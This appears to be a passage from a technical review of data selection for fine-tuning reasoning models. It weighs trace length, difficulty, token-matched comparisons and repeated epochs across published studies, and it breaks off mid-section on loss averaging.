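The weight w ranges from 0, where only length counts, to 1, where only difficulty counts. Of the five values tested, 0.25 worked best, which gives length three times the weight of difficulty. The scores below are averages over 16 attempts at each problem. AMC23 is an easier contest from 2023.

| Training set | AIME24 | AIME25 | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
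| Random 10% | 33.1 | 26.7 | 75.3 |
| Hardest 10% | 41.0 | 31.2 | 78.7 |
| Longest 10% | 42.5 | 31.2 | 80.5 |
| Combined ranking, 10% | 43.3 | 33.5 | 80.8 |
| Full pool | 46.5 | 35.2 | 81.6 |

Selecting examples by trace length or by difficulty clearly beat random selection. Length did slightly better than difficulty, but the gap on AIME24 was less than half a problem. Combining the two did little better than length alone, which suggests the two rankings contain much of the same information.

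These results differ from those for s1, where the longest 1,000 examples did no better than a random 1,000 on the mathematics tests. Yang and colleagues' sets were about 20 times larger, their pool contained only mathematics, and their teacher was R1. Any of these could be the reason.

Yang and colleagues also compared training on the longest, middle and shortest traces, using 2%, 5% and 10% of the pool. The longest worked best at every size, and the shortest sometimes made the model worse than before fine-tuning. However, the shortest traces were extreme in more than length, since the examples given of short traces include one for a question about adding 6, 4 and 30 and one with an empty reasoning section. In a separate test, problems the base model couldn't solve made better training examples than ones it could, but Yang and colleagues didn't match the two groups for length.

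None of these comparisons includes hard problems with short traces or easy problems with long ones. Without such sets, we can't tell whether the hardest 10% did well because its problems were hard or because R1's traces for them were longer. The longest 10% also had the most tokens.

Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, come closer to separating the effects of trace length and problem difficulty. They ran more than 1,000 experiments to build the OpenThoughts3 dataset, most of which fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31,600 examples. They first tested ways of choosing questions. For code, the best method was to keep the questions that GPT-4o-mini rated hardest. For mathematics and science, it was to keep the questions that drew the longest answers from a language model. The best methods improved on random selection by about 4 points for mathematics and 6 for code.

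For this filter, Guha and colleagues measured the length of answers from an ordinary chat model, but they trained on answers from R1. The filter was a way of finding good questions, and it may have worked because questions that need long answers tend to be harder. R1 probably also wrote longer traces for those questions, so we still can't rule out that the improvement came from length.

Guha and colleagues then tested length without changing the questions. R1 answered each question 16 times, and they kept the eight longest answers, the eight shortest or a random selection. For mathematics, random selection did better than any of the filters. Keeping the shortest answers averaged 63.7% on the mathematics tests, against 64.8% for random answers, each with a standard error of about one point. For science, keeping the longest answers was the best filter, but the advantage was too small for Guha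 and colleagues to use it in the final dataset.

*OpenMMReasoner* (2025), a project on reasoning about images and text, found that filtering examples by difficulty lowered performance, as did removing those with extremely short responses. The researchers attribute the drop to a loss of variety in the answers, and they kept all 583,000 examples.

In *OpenThoughts*, length helped in choosing mathematics questions but made little difference in choosing among R1's answers to the same question. This suggests that much of the benefit of selecting long traces comes from the questions that produce them. Du and colleagues found that longer solutions to the same problems helped, but they had only 50 examples, and their shortest solutions averaged about 2,400 tokens. The results may differ because R1's shorter answers were already long enough to show the model how to reason, and because 31,600 examples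 gave it many more chances to learn.

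## At a fixed number of tokens, are a few long examples better than many short ones?

Most of the experiments so far kept the number of examples fixed, so the sets with longer traces also had more tokens. Researchers can avoid this by giving every set the same number of tokens and using fewer examples when the examples are longer. If the long examples still produce a better model, the number of tokens can't be the reason.

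Few researchers have tried this. The two most direct comparisons point in opposite directions, and the differences they found are both under two points.

Studies still often compare datasets with the same number of examples, even though the amount of text in them can differ greatly. *DeGMatch* (2026), a study of how to select reasoning data, reports token counts for several sets of 10,000 mathematics examples. A set chosen for length has 142.3 million tokens, a random set has 60.3 million, and one chosen by a rule called RSR has 34.9 million. The first set has about four times as many tokens as the last, so any comparison between them also tests the effect of training on more text.

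### What a fixed budget can separate

The grid below gives the token volume for three example counts and three lengths.

| | 1,000 tokens each | 4,000 tokens each | 10,000 tokens each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 examples | 0.4 million | 1.6 million | **4 million** |
| 1,000 examples | 1 million | **4 million** | 10 million |
| 4,000 examples | **4 million** | 16 million | 40 million |

Moving along a row raises example length and token volume together, as in the length series that kept N fixed. Moving down a column adds examples of the same length, so a gain could come from the extra tokens or the wider variety of problems, but not from length.

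The three sets in bold all have four million tokens. If only volume matters, they should work equally well. If length matters in itself, the set with 400 examples of 10,000 tokens should work best, and if variety matters most, the set with 4,000 examples of 1,000 tokens should. A tie would be hard to interpret, because the benefit of longer examples might cancel out the harm of having fewer. A clear win for the long examples would be more informative, because they cover fewer problems.

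Even then, length might only be a proxy for problem difficulty or the choice of teacher, unless the long and short traces come from the same teacher and cover the same problems.

The number of parameter updates can also confound the comparison. With 16 examples per batch, one epoch takes 25 updates on 400 long examples and 250 on 4,000 short ones. A model might do better with the short examples simply because it received more updates. Researchers can avoid this by putting the same number of tokens in each batch, rather than the same number of examples.

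Researchers have matched token counts before. *Fine-tuning Large Language Models with Sequential Instructions* (2024) describes training on prompts that each contain a series of tasks, which makes the responses longer. To check that the extra text wasn't responsible for the results, the researchers cut their set from 52,000 examples to 36,000 to match the ordinary set's total output tokens. They also built a stricter control of 40,000 examples, each with a counterpart of the same length.

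### Eleven thousand tokens of short texts

In *A Scaling Law for Token Efficiency in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Lagasse, Kierans and colleagues (2025) compared sets with nearly equal token volumes. They fine-tuned four small models (135 million to one billion parameters) on BRICC, a collection of 1,530 text segments labeled for gender bias. They filled each token budget with the longest texts, the shortest texts, or texts close to the median length. The table gives averages for each strategy.

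| Strategy | Examples | Mean length | Token volume | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few long | 171 | 67.6 | 11,558 | 0.278 |
| Many short | 455 | 25.4 | 11,570 | 0.294 |
| Balanced | 347 | 33.3 | 11,545 | 0.294 |

The few long examples did 1.6 points worse than the others. On subsets of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the gap was one point, 0.33 to 0.34. The MMLU table lists the same three token volumes as the BRICC table, which looks like a copying error. Multiplying its example counts by its mean lengths gives about 2,350 tokens for the few long examples and 1,720 for the many short ones, so the MMLU sets may not have had equal numbers of tokens.

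Lagasse and colleagues propose a formula for accuracy after fine-tuning:

Accuracy = A · V^β · M^γ + E

Here M is the number of parameters in the model, V is the "dataset volume", and A, β, γ and E are constants to be fitted. They define V as N × L, which they acknowledge is the total number of tokens. For a given model, the formula therefore predicts the same accuracy for 171 long examples as for 455 short ones. It can't explain the difference in the table, even though they present it as a way of accounting for the composition of a dataset.

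To get around this, they fit the formula separately for each strategy. They first choose a value of E between 0.20 and 0.30, then estimate the exponents by regression on

ln(Accuracy − E) = ln A + β · ln V + γ · ln M

They report that β and γ vary systematically between strategies, which would mean that extra tokens improve accuracy more in some kinds of set than in others. They don't give the fitted values, so we can't tell which kind benefits most from more tokens. Because E is at least 0.20, the part of the formula that depends on tokens and model size explains less than 0.1 of each average accuracy on BRICC.

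A formula that could separate composition from volume would give N and L their own exponents:

Accuracy = A · N^α · L^λ · M^γ + E

Substituting L = V / N turns this into

Accuracy = A · V^λ · N^(α − λ) · M^γ + E

At a fixed volume, many short examples are better than a few long ones if α is greater than λ, and worse if α is less than λ. If the two are equal, N cancels out and the formula reduces to the original. Fitting this version to all three strategies at once would test whether composition matters.

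We could learn little about reasoning traces from even a precise answer for BRICC, because its "long" examples average 68 tokens, or a few sentences. The entire training set has about as many tokens as one average response in the second version of LIMO.

The model's output is also different. In a classification task, the text is the prompt and the response is only a label, so longer texts give the model more to read but no more to write. The set of many short texts has 455 labels and the set of few long texts has 171, so the first gives the model 2.7 times as many answers to learn from. If the loss covers only the labels, the sets match in total tokens but differ widely in response tokens. The comparison by Necula and colleagues, which also matched total tokens, has the same weakness.

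The 1.6-point difference on BRICC is also very hard to interpret because the models had apparently not learned the task. Average accuracy was below 30% for every strategy. About four-fifths of BRICC's segments belong to the "bias" class, so a model that always gave that label would be right about 80% of the time on a test with the same mix.

### Coding traces from the same pool

In *Z1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison with reasoning traces. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on different subsets of 107,000 coding problems with traces by QwQ-32B-Preview.

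The selection procedure starts with an empty set and a token budget. It takes the longest remaining example, adds it if it fits, and repeats until the budget or the pool runs out. The other version takes the shortest remaining example each time. The two sets therefore have the same number of tokens, 74 million each, but different numbers of examples. A random selection of 64,000 examples also has 74 million tokens.

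The table also includes a smaller random set and the full pool. LiveCodeBench is a collection of 880 competition programming problems. The last column gives the average number of tokens the fine-tuned model used per problem, with thinking limited to about 4,096 tokens.

| Training set | Examples | Mean length | Tokens | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench | MATH500 | Average | Thinking tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
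| Longest first | 33,000 | 2,216 | 74M | 42.4 | 32.7 | 77.2 | 50.8 | 1,617 |
| Random | 64,000 | 1,156 | 74M | 41.9 | 34.1 | 74.4 | 50.1 | 1,390 |
| Shortest first | 90,000 | 807 | 74M | 39.4 | 34.1 | 73.8 | 49.1 | 1,257 |
| Random, small | 16,000 | 1,157 | 19M | 40.9 | 32.2 | 72.4 | 48.5 | 1,236 |
| Full pool | 107,000 | 1,159 | 124M | 47.5 | 35.3 | 76.4 | 53.1 | 1,507 |

With 74 million tokens, average scores rise with example length, from 49.1% to 50.8%. Yu and colleagues take this as evidence that trace length is critical. But the pattern depends on the test. The longest examples gave the best results on MATH500 and GPQA Diamond, beating the shortest by 17 problems and six questions respectively. They gave the worst result on LiveCodeBench, by 12 problems.

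LiveCodeBench is the test closest to the training data, since all the examples are coding problems. More problems may help with similar tasks, while longer traces may teach habits that are also useful in mathematics and science. But the LiveCodeBench gap is only 1.4 points, and each score has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the gap may be due to chance. The models also made only one attempt at each problem.

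The comparison probably understates any effect of length, because the sets overlap. Each uses 74 million of the pool's 124 million tokens, so the longest-first and shortest-first sets must share at least 24 million tokens, about a third of each set. Sets of 20 million tokens would have allowed a much sharper contrast.

Two other differences could have affected the results. Longer traces in this pool probably belong to harder problems, and Yu and colleagues didn't control for difficulty. If they used the same batch size of 128 examples throughout, the model trained on the shortest-first set got 2.7 times as many updates per epoch. The extra updates might have helped that model, but it still had the lower average.

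The model trained on long traces also uses more thinking tokens, which can raise scores by itself. On GPQA Diamond, it used 2,695 tokens per question, against 1,979 for the model trained on short traces. When Yu and colleagues varied the thinking limit for their finished model, which was trained on the full pool, its GPQA Diamond score rose from 41.9% to 47.5% as its average thinking increased from 1,548 to 2,470 tokens. At that rate, the extra thinking could account for the whole three-point advantage on GPQA Diamond. A similar calculation for MATH500 accounts for only about a third of the 3.4-point advantage.

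Token volume also matters in these results. The full pool and the random sets have the same mean length, and the average score rises from 48.5% with 19 million tokens to 53.1% with 124 million. The full pool beats the longest-first set by 2.3 points on average, which is more than the gap between the longest-first and shortest-first sets. On MATH500, though, the longest 33,000 examples, which contain 60% of the tokens, did slightly better than all 107,000.

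### The same problems with long and short solutions

Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) found a much larger difference in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on solutions to the 7,500 training problems in the MATH collection. QwQ-32B-Preview wrote the long solutions, and Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, a model that answers without extended reasoning, wrote the short ones. They sampled between 32 and 256 solutions for each problem and kept the correct ones.

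The plot of accuracy against total training tokens lets us compare long and short solutions at similar volumes. Both sets use the same problems, so the set of short solutions has more solutions per problem rather than more problems.

Increasing the volume of short solutions from about 0.25 billion to 1.5 billion tokens raised MATH500 accuracy by about three points, and accuracy soon leveled off below 55%. Long solutions reached more than 70% at 3.5 billion tokens and were still improving. Even if the short solutions had kept adding about one point per doubling, they would have reached only about 56% at 3.5 billion tokens, so having fewer tokens can't explain why they did worse.

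Long solutions may have had little advantage at smaller volumes, so the better choice may depend on the number of tokens. In another experiment, Yeo and colleagues trained the same model on about 200,000 of QwQ's solutions, and it scored 54.1% on MATH500. Assuming the 3.5 billion tokens came from the run with 256 samples per problem, 200,000 solutions would be about 0.4 billion tokens. At that volume, training on long solutions would have given about the same score that training on short ones eventually reached.

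The use of two different teachers is a serious confound. QwQ's responses include checks and alternative approaches, while the other teacher's mostly go straight to an answer. That difference, rather than length, could explain the gap between the curves.

Yeo and colleagues also made long traces artificially. They prompted an ordinary model to clarify the problem, split it into parts and solve one step at a time, used a stronger model, OpenAI's o1-mini, to write reflections on the work, and joined the pieces. With about 200,000 examples, the model trained on these traces scored 48.2% on MATH500, six points below the model trained on QwQ's traces. On a sample of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, it scored 18.1%, compared with 32.0% for the QwQ-trained model. The two sets had similar numbers of examples but were not matched for tokens. Still, the result makes it less likely that long traces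 work equally well however they are made.

### More problems or more traces per problem?

With a fixed number of tokens, longer traces mean fewer examples. How much this hurts performance depends partly on whether the lost examples would have been new problems or more solutions to the same ones. Several experiments test this by varying the number of problems while keeping the number of examples fixed.

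Guha and colleagues varied the number of answers per question in sets of 31,600 examples, all with answers by R1. A set with one answer per question needs 31,600 questions, while a set with 16 needs only 1,975. The answers should be similar in length across the sets, so the token volume should stay roughly the same.

Going from one answer per question to 16, with a sixteenth as many questions, made little difference, and the direction of the effect was inconsistent. In the mathematics sets, after removing duplicate questions, it lowered the average over all tests from 41.7% to 40.1%. In the science sets, it raised the average from 35.0% to 36.2%. The paper's text names four answers per question as the best choice for mathematics, but in its full results one answer scored highest on the mathematics tests, with 66.0% against 62.6% for four and 63.6% for 16.

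This suggests that a set of long traces may not lose much by covering fewer problems. But the smallest number of problems in these runs was almost 2,000, and going from 4,000 to 400 might be more harmful.

*Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports a smaller experiment in which researchers trained a model on its own solutions to GSM8K problems before reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers. With 7,408 examples in total, 16 solutions to each of 463 problems worked about 7% better, in relative terms, than one solution to each of many more problems. The 16 solutions took deliberately different approaches, so the result may not hold for 16 ordinary samples from a teacher model.

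Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, reach the opposite conclusion with much larger sets. They built seven sets, from 36,000 to 2.2 million examples, with similar distributions of response length. They then fitted the average score on two AIME and two LiveCodeBench tests to

score = a · log₂(prompts) + b · log₂(responses per prompt) + c

They found a = 4.83 and b = 2.64, and concluded that new prompts probably help more than extra responses. They had rescaled both variables to the same spread, so these numbers aren't gains per doubling. The number of prompts varied over about 3.4 doublings and responses per prompt over about 2.5, so the difference per doubling is probably smaller than the coefficients suggest. They also fitted three constants to only seven data points.

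Extra responses still helped. Between their last two sets, Liu and colleagues kept about the same prompts but nearly doubled the number of responses per prompt, and accuracy on the 2025 AIME rose from 41.3% to 49.3%. Response lengths were similar, so the gain came from more text rather than longer traces.

These experiments suggest what a researcher might lose by using fewer examples. None of them varies the length of the traces, so they don't measure what longer traces would add.

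### The missing experiment

Measured in tokens, the sets used by Lagasse and colleagues are about 400 times smaller than s1K, the matched sets in *Z1* are about 16 times larger, and the largest set used by Yeo and colleagues is more than 700 times larger. None of these studies tests how best to divide the four to ten million tokens of a typical thousand-example reasoning set between long and short examples.

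A better experiment would use one teacher and a group of problems for which that teacher has written both short and long correct solutions. Four training sets would be enough:

| Training set | Problems | Traces per problem | Length of each trace | Token volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One long trace | 400 | 1 | 8,000 | 3.2 million |
| Four short traces | 400 | 4 | 2,000 | 3.2 million |
| More problems | 1,600 | 1 | 2,000 | 3.2 million |
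| One short trace | 400 | 1 | 2,000 | 0.8 million |

Comparing one long trace with four short ones would test the effect of length, because the problems and the token volume are the same. Comparing four short traces with one short trace would test the effect of volume, because the problems and the trace length are the same. The set with more problems would show whether variety matters when volume, length and the number of examples are fixed, provided the extra problems are as difficult as the original 400.

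Each batch should contain the same number of tokens, so that the three larger sets get the same number of updates. Researchers should also train several models on each set, test them on a few hundred problems and compare them under the same limits on thinking. A long solution would probably still contain more checking than a short one, so the experiment couldn't fully separate length from reasoning style.

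Du and colleagues already had 512 QwQ solutions to each of 50 problems, enough to compare sets of nearly equal token volume. If they had used three solutions per problem in their 2K set, its token count would have been within 10% of their 8K set's.

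## Can repeating a few long traces replace collecting more of them?

The comparisons above match sets by their distinct tokens, but a developer can also train on the same traces more than once, as Muennighoff and colleagues did with s1K and Ye and colleagues with LIMO. If repeating a trace helps a model about as much as adding a new one, a set with few distinct tokens can still provide a lot of useful training.

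In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) compared runs with the same number of parameter updates. Many passes through a small set of reasoning traces, also called chains of thought (CoT), beat one pass through a large set by a wide margin.

### Equal updates, unequal data

Kopiczko and colleagues started from the Dolci Think data for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, which covers mathematics, code, instruction following and chat. They removed examples of more than 10,000 tokens and drew random subsets of 200 to 51,200 traces, each contained in the next larger one. They then trained the base versions of Olmo3-7B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B for between 1 and 256 epochs. With a batch size of one,

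updates = traces × epochs

and no run had more than 51,200 updates. Each run started again from the base model. The table compares two of the Olmo3-7B runs, with L as the mean length of a trace.

| | One epoch | 32 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct traces | 51,200 | 1,600 |
| Distinct tokens | 51,200 × L | 1,600 × L |
| Updates | 51,200 | 51,200 |
| Processed tokens | 51,200 × L | 51,200 × L |
| End-of-response tokens seen | 51,200 | 51,200 |
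| Average accuracy | 17% | 39% |

L is about the same in both columns because the smaller set is a random sample of the larger one. Accuracy is the average over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA Diamond, with several attempts at each question.

The better model trained on 1/32 as much distinct text, so distinct token volume can't explain its lead. Neither can processed tokens or mean length, which hardly differ. Even a set of 400 traces, with at most four million tokens in total (fewer than s1K), gave 38% when repeated 128 times.

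Kopiczko and colleagues tuned the learning rate on the single-epoch run and used the best value everywhere. This favors the large set, so the comparison may understate the benefit of repetition. They used only one random seed, but on all three tests, all three models did much better with 16 epochs on 3,200 traces than with one epoch on 51,200.

The 10,000-token limit is a bigger restriction. Traces in the second version of LIMO average about 11,100 tokens, so the filter would have removed many of them. The result may not hold for the longest traces.

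### How much of the gain comes from finishing?

After one epoch on 51,200 traces, Olmo3-7B finished only 24% of its answers before the limit of 30,000 tokens. With 32 epochs, that share rose to 89%. Unfinished answers count as wrong, so a model can gain many points just by learning to finish within the limit.

Both models had seen the end of a response 51,200 times, so the number of endings can't explain the difference. The number of endings can matter in other cases. When Muennighoff and colleagues cut s1K's examples off at 4,096 tokens, 74% of them lost their endings. The model trained on the shortened examples averaged about 20,700 thinking tokens per AIME24 problem, three times as many as the model trained on whole examples, and scored 30% instead of 50%.

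For GPQA Diamond, Kopiczko and colleagues also report accuracy among finished answers only:

| Epochs | Traces | Finished | Correct, if finished | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 30.8% | 43.0% | 13.3% |
| 4 | 12,800 | 61.6% | 45.7% | 28.2% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 98.6% | 40.6% | 40.0% |

The last column is the product of the two before it. Accuracy among finished answers barely changed, so on this test the gain comes almost entirely from finishing more often. (These overall scores are two to eight points higher than the GPQA scores in the paper's main results, but the pattern is the same.)

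However, the single-epoch model probably finished the easier questions, which would inflate its 43.0%. The model trained for 16 epochs finished nearly all the questions, including the hard ones, and was right almost as often. It may therefore reason somewhat better too.

Another way to separate the two effects is to score each unfinished answer as a random guess among four options, with a 25% chance of being right. The single-epoch model would then score about 31% and the 16-epoch model about 40%, which shrinks the gap from 27 points to 10. A better test would stop each model at the limit and make it answer, as Muennighoff and colleagues did with budget forcing. Forced answers would be especially informative on the AIME, where guessing wouldn't help because there are 1,000 possible answers.

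### Memorization as a sign of when to stop

Kopiczko and colleagues measured memorization by token accuracy, the share of response tokens in the training set that the model ranks as most likely given the correct preceding text. The table shows average test accuracy with 51,200 updates, and token accuracy in brackets.

| Epochs | Traces | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2 (75.7) | 15.0 (76.6) | 8.4 (76.6) |
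| 4 | 12,800 | 27.6 (84.1) | 25.4 (84.2) | 21.8 (88.5) |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5 (92.2) | 33.4 (91.6) | 29.1 (96.1) |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5 (98.0) | 37.6 (97.7) | 25.7 (99.9) |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8 (100) | 36.2 (100) | 22.9 (100) |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4 (100) | 30.4 (100) | 12.4 (100) |

Test accuracy stops rising around when the model has memorized its training traces. Kopiczko and colleagues therefore suggest adding epochs until token accuracy on those traces approaches 100%, which a developer can check without running benchmarks. Qwen3-4B did best on the tests at 96% token accuracy and had lost six points by 32 epochs, so waiting for exactly 100% would be a mistake with that model.

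The later declines in both Qwen models could be due to having too few traces (400) rather than to repetition, because runs with more epochs also had fewer traces. Qwen3-4B also had a higher learning rate than the other two models, which may be why it memorized its traces in fewer epochs.

These models overfit by the usual measure, because their loss on 1,000 held-out traces increased substantially as the number of epochs rose. Test accuracy improved over the same range. The loss can rise while accuracy improves because it measures how well a model predicts the exact wording of someone else's solution. A model that has become very confident in one way of writing a step has a high loss when the held-out trace words that step differently, even if both versions lead to the right answer.

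Greater confidence might also help a model finish its response. Repetition made Olmo3-7B's predictions less spread out, and a model that seldom samples unlikely tokens may digress less over thousands of tokens. Sampling more conservatively from the single-epoch model would test this. Kopiczko and colleagues leave the cause open, though they suggest that repetition may elicit existing abilities more than it teaches new ones.

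Olmo3-7B's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell less after many epochs on 200 traces than after one epoch on a larger set with the same number of updates.

### Traces with wrong answers

Kopiczko and colleagues tested whether mistakes in training traces do a lot of harm, as we might expect if the model memorizes the traces. They had Qwen3-8B solve mathematics problems, separated its right answers from its wrong ones, and trained Olmo3-7B on each group. After 16 epochs on 400 traces, the model trained on wrong answers scored higher than the one trained on right answers on AIME 2024 (40.0% to 37.3%) and GPQA Diamond (29.3% to 23.4%), and about a point lower on AIME 2025.

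These differences are too small to show that wrong answers are better, but they make it unlikely that correctness matters much here. Du and colleagues found the same with 50 traces. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that the wrong answers may come from harder problems, which could make up for the errors. Wrong traces also tend to be longer, so that set may have contained more tokens. A trace with a wrong final answer can still have mostly sound steps.

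A survey by Yu and colleagues reports that traces paraphrased by a language model worked better than manually constructed ones, even when the paraphrased traces contained errors. One explanation is that a model learns more easily from text that resembles its own output.

### New traces still help

The same mathematics experiments show where repetition stops helping. The table gives Olmo3-7B's average accuracy after training on traces from Qwen3-8B, including those with wrong answers. The number of traces is in brackets.

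| Epochs | 6,400 updates | 25,600 updates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.6 (6,400) | 13.3 (25,600) |
| 4 | 22.1 (1,600) | 24.1 (6,400) |
| 8 | 25.4 (800) | 33.3 (3,200) |
| 16 | 26.1 (400) | 35.5 (1,600) |
| 32 | 24.5 (200) | 30.1 (800) |

With 16 epochs, going from 400 traces to 1,600 raised accuracy from 26.1% to 35.5%. This also quadrupled the number of updates, so longer training could explain some of the gain. In the right-hand column, where the number of updates is fixed at 25,600, 1,600 traces seen 16 times beat 800 traces seen 32 times by more than five points, although both runs processed about the same number of tokens.

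The benefit of new traces also depends on the number of training epochs. Quadrupling the set added less than three points with one epoch, but eight or nine points with 8 or 16 epochs. A developer who adds traces and trains for only one epoch could easily conclude that more data doesn't help.

The teacher also matters. When the much weaker Qwen3-0.6B generated the traces, increasing their number from 400 to 1,600 at 16 epochs barely changed accuracy, from 20.6% to 20.8%. Repetition still helped.

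### A separate test with a larger model

Ren, Wang and colleagues ran a similar comparison in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) on Qwen3-14B-Base, using only mathematics problems and correct solutions by Qwen3-32B. They allowed responses of up to 16,384 tokens and used larger batches. All three runs below had 640 updates.

| Traces | Epochs | Batch size | AIME24 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
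|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,480 | 1 | 32 | 48.0 | 92.9 | 46.8 | 45.4 |
| 2,560 | 8 | 32 | 61.7 | 94.9 | 59.9 | 51.7 |
| 20,480 | 8 | 256 | 66.0 | 95.1 | 63.3 | 55.1 |

The first two runs processed about the same number of tokens, and the one that repeated traces scored higher on all four tests. The finding therefore probably doesn't depend on a batch size of one or on the Dolci data. Repeating the large set worked best, scoring about four points higher on AIME24 than repeating the small one. That run also processed eight times as many tokens, so the new traces may explain only part of the gain.

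Ren and colleagues also followed models through training. On many tests, scores fell at first and then recovered, while responses became much longer and then shorter again. Early on, the models kept exploring unproductive paths. A single epoch may leave a model at that stage, which would fit Olmo3-7B's unfinished answers. But this doesn't explain why 640 updates on repeated traces improve a model more than 640 updates on new ones.

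More epochs can eventually do harm, depending on the learning rate. Ren and colleagues found that 16 epochs did no harm when the rate decayed during training. When they doubled the rate and kept it constant, scores fell on most tests, including mathematics, and responses grew longer again.

Other researchers recommend far fewer epochs. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) puts the start of overfitting in conventional fine-tuning between the second and fourth epochs. In pretraining, a common rule of thumb is that repeating data brings little benefit beyond about four epochs, although *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026) notes that one developer reported gains from up to 12 epochs on synthetic data. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues, in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, found that repeating part of the pretraining data does systematic damage, measured by the loss on held-out text. That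 loss also rose in Kopiczko and colleagues' runs, but the results may conflict less than they seem to, because the loss matters less for a reasoning model, which only has to reach the right answer, than for a pretrained model, which has to predict all kinds of text.

### How much repetition did s1 and LIMO use?

The table compares the two best-known small reasoning sets with the runs on Olmo3-7B. The figures for Olmo3-7B are upper limits based on the 10,000-token cap.

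| Run | Traces | Epochs | Updates | Distinct tokens | Processed tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | 1,000 | 5 | 315 | 4.7 million | 24 million |
| LIMO, second version | 800 | 15 | about 190 | 8.9 million | 133 million |
| Olmo3-7B, repeated | 1,600 | 32 | 51,200 | up to 16 million | up to 512 million |
| Olmo3-7B, one epoch | 51,200 | 1 | 51,200 | up to 512 million | up to 512 million |

LIMO trained for 15 epochs, close to the point where Olmo3-7B stopped improving, while s1 trained for only five. We can't conclude that s1 trained too briefly, because it used a much larger model, bigger batches and far fewer updates. Token accuracy on s1K would be a better guide than the number of epochs to whether s1 trained long enough.

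Repetition could also affect how we interpret comparisons between small and large sets. Muennighoff and colleagues used 56 times as many GPU hours to train on their full pool as on s1K, about what they would need to train on both for the same number of epochs. They therefore probably repeated both sets equally often, yet training on the full pool gave little better results. Ye and colleagues used the same settings for all their sets of 400 to 2,000 examples, and in that range more examples did help. If they trained for fewer epochs on OpenThoughts-114k than on LIMO, that could be one reason the OpenThoughts-114k model scored surprisingly low.

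### Which traces are worth repeating?

Repetition may suit long traces better than short ones. In *Zipping the Thought*, Matsutani, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) tested this with made-up arithmetic problems, each a chain of additions, subtractions and multiplications. They wrote the solutions as three kinds of trace. Explicit traces show every operation in turn, composed traces combine two operations into one step, and implicit traces omit some operations.

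Matsutani and colleagues trained two 3-billion-parameter models on 6,000 examples for one epoch, the same 6,000 for 64 epochs, or 384,000 for one epoch, then tested them on longer chains than they had trained on. Repeating the 6,000 examples improved accuracy with composed traces but lowered it with implicit ones. They suggest that a model may memorize a solution when the trace doesn't show how to get from one step to the next.

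At the same number of processed examples, new problems also helped more with shortened traces than with explicit ones. If real reasoning traces behave the same way, a developer who shortens them to save tokens will need more distinct examples. However, the problems are far simpler than competition mathematics, and every step follows mechanically from the last.

### What happens when the model trains again?

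Developers often follow reasoning training with another stage, such as instruction tuning. Sheikh (2026) found in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* that repetition can make a model's reasoning fragile during that later stage, even when it does no visible harm beforehand.

Sheikh trained Qwen3.5-9B-Base on its own correct solutions to mathematics problems, using LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of added ones, called an adapter. Each of three models had 140 updates of 32 examples:

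- One saw 579 solutions about eight times each.
- One saw 4,480 solutions once each.
- One returned to the same 579 problems about eight times, but with a new solution each time.

All three then solved about 95% of the 221 test problems from MATH500 when made to reason first. After one epoch of instruction tuning on the same adapter, the model with repeated solutions fell to 86.0%, while the other two stayed at about 95%. The third model had as few problems as the first, so repeating the same text caused the drop. In tests with a higher learning rate, the model with repeated solutions fell further, to 59.3% and 22.5%.

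Five updates on reasoning data restored nearly all of the lost reasoning ability, so the later training had suppressed it without erasing it. Merging the adapter into the original weights and starting a new one prevented the loss from ordinary instruction tuning, but only some of the loss in a harsher test.

These results may not apply directly to s1 and LIMO, which updated all of the model's weights. Sheikh's model could also solve almost all the test problems before training, so neither repetition nor new data could improve its accuracy much. But the loss recurred with a stronger model's traces and with two other models. Its size varied almost fivefold between runs of the main experiment.

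For a developer with few training problems, new solutions to the same problems may be a good compromise. They add distinct tokens, and in Sheikh's main experiment they avoided the damage without lowering accuracy.

Repetition did worse when the model had to learn something new. Sheikh used the same three schedules to teach multiplication of five-digit numbers in base 7, where the original model solved only 0.2% of problems within the token limit. The model trained on repeated solutions solved 37.9%, the model that saw each solution once solved 66.3%, and the model trained on new solutions to the same problems scored in between. This is only one artificial task, but it suggests that repetition is a poor substitute for new examples when the model doesn't already have the skill.

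## How could longer traces improve a model?

Repeating traces helped Olmo3-7B largely by teaching it to finish its answers. Longer traces might help in the same way. They might also give the model more text to learn from, train it to reason at greater length, or teach it to check its work. These explanations are compatible, but they predict that different changes would remove the benefit.

| If long traces help because | the benefit should shrink when |
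|---|---|
| each example has more tokens to learn from | every example gets equal weight, or the extra tokens are trivial to predict |
| the model learns to think for longer | the fine-tuned model may write no more than the original did |
| complete traces show the model how to finish | researchers cut off the ends of the traces |
| long traces contain checking, backtracking and second attempts | researchers scramble the steps or replace them with filler of the same length |

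### How much weight does a long response get?

Training code turns the sum of the token losses into an average, and there are two common ways to do it. If a batch has B responses, and response i has nᵢ tokens with a total loss of Sᵢ, then

token average = (S₁ + … + S_B) / (n₁ + … + n_B)

example average = (S₁/n₁ + … + S_B/n_B) / B

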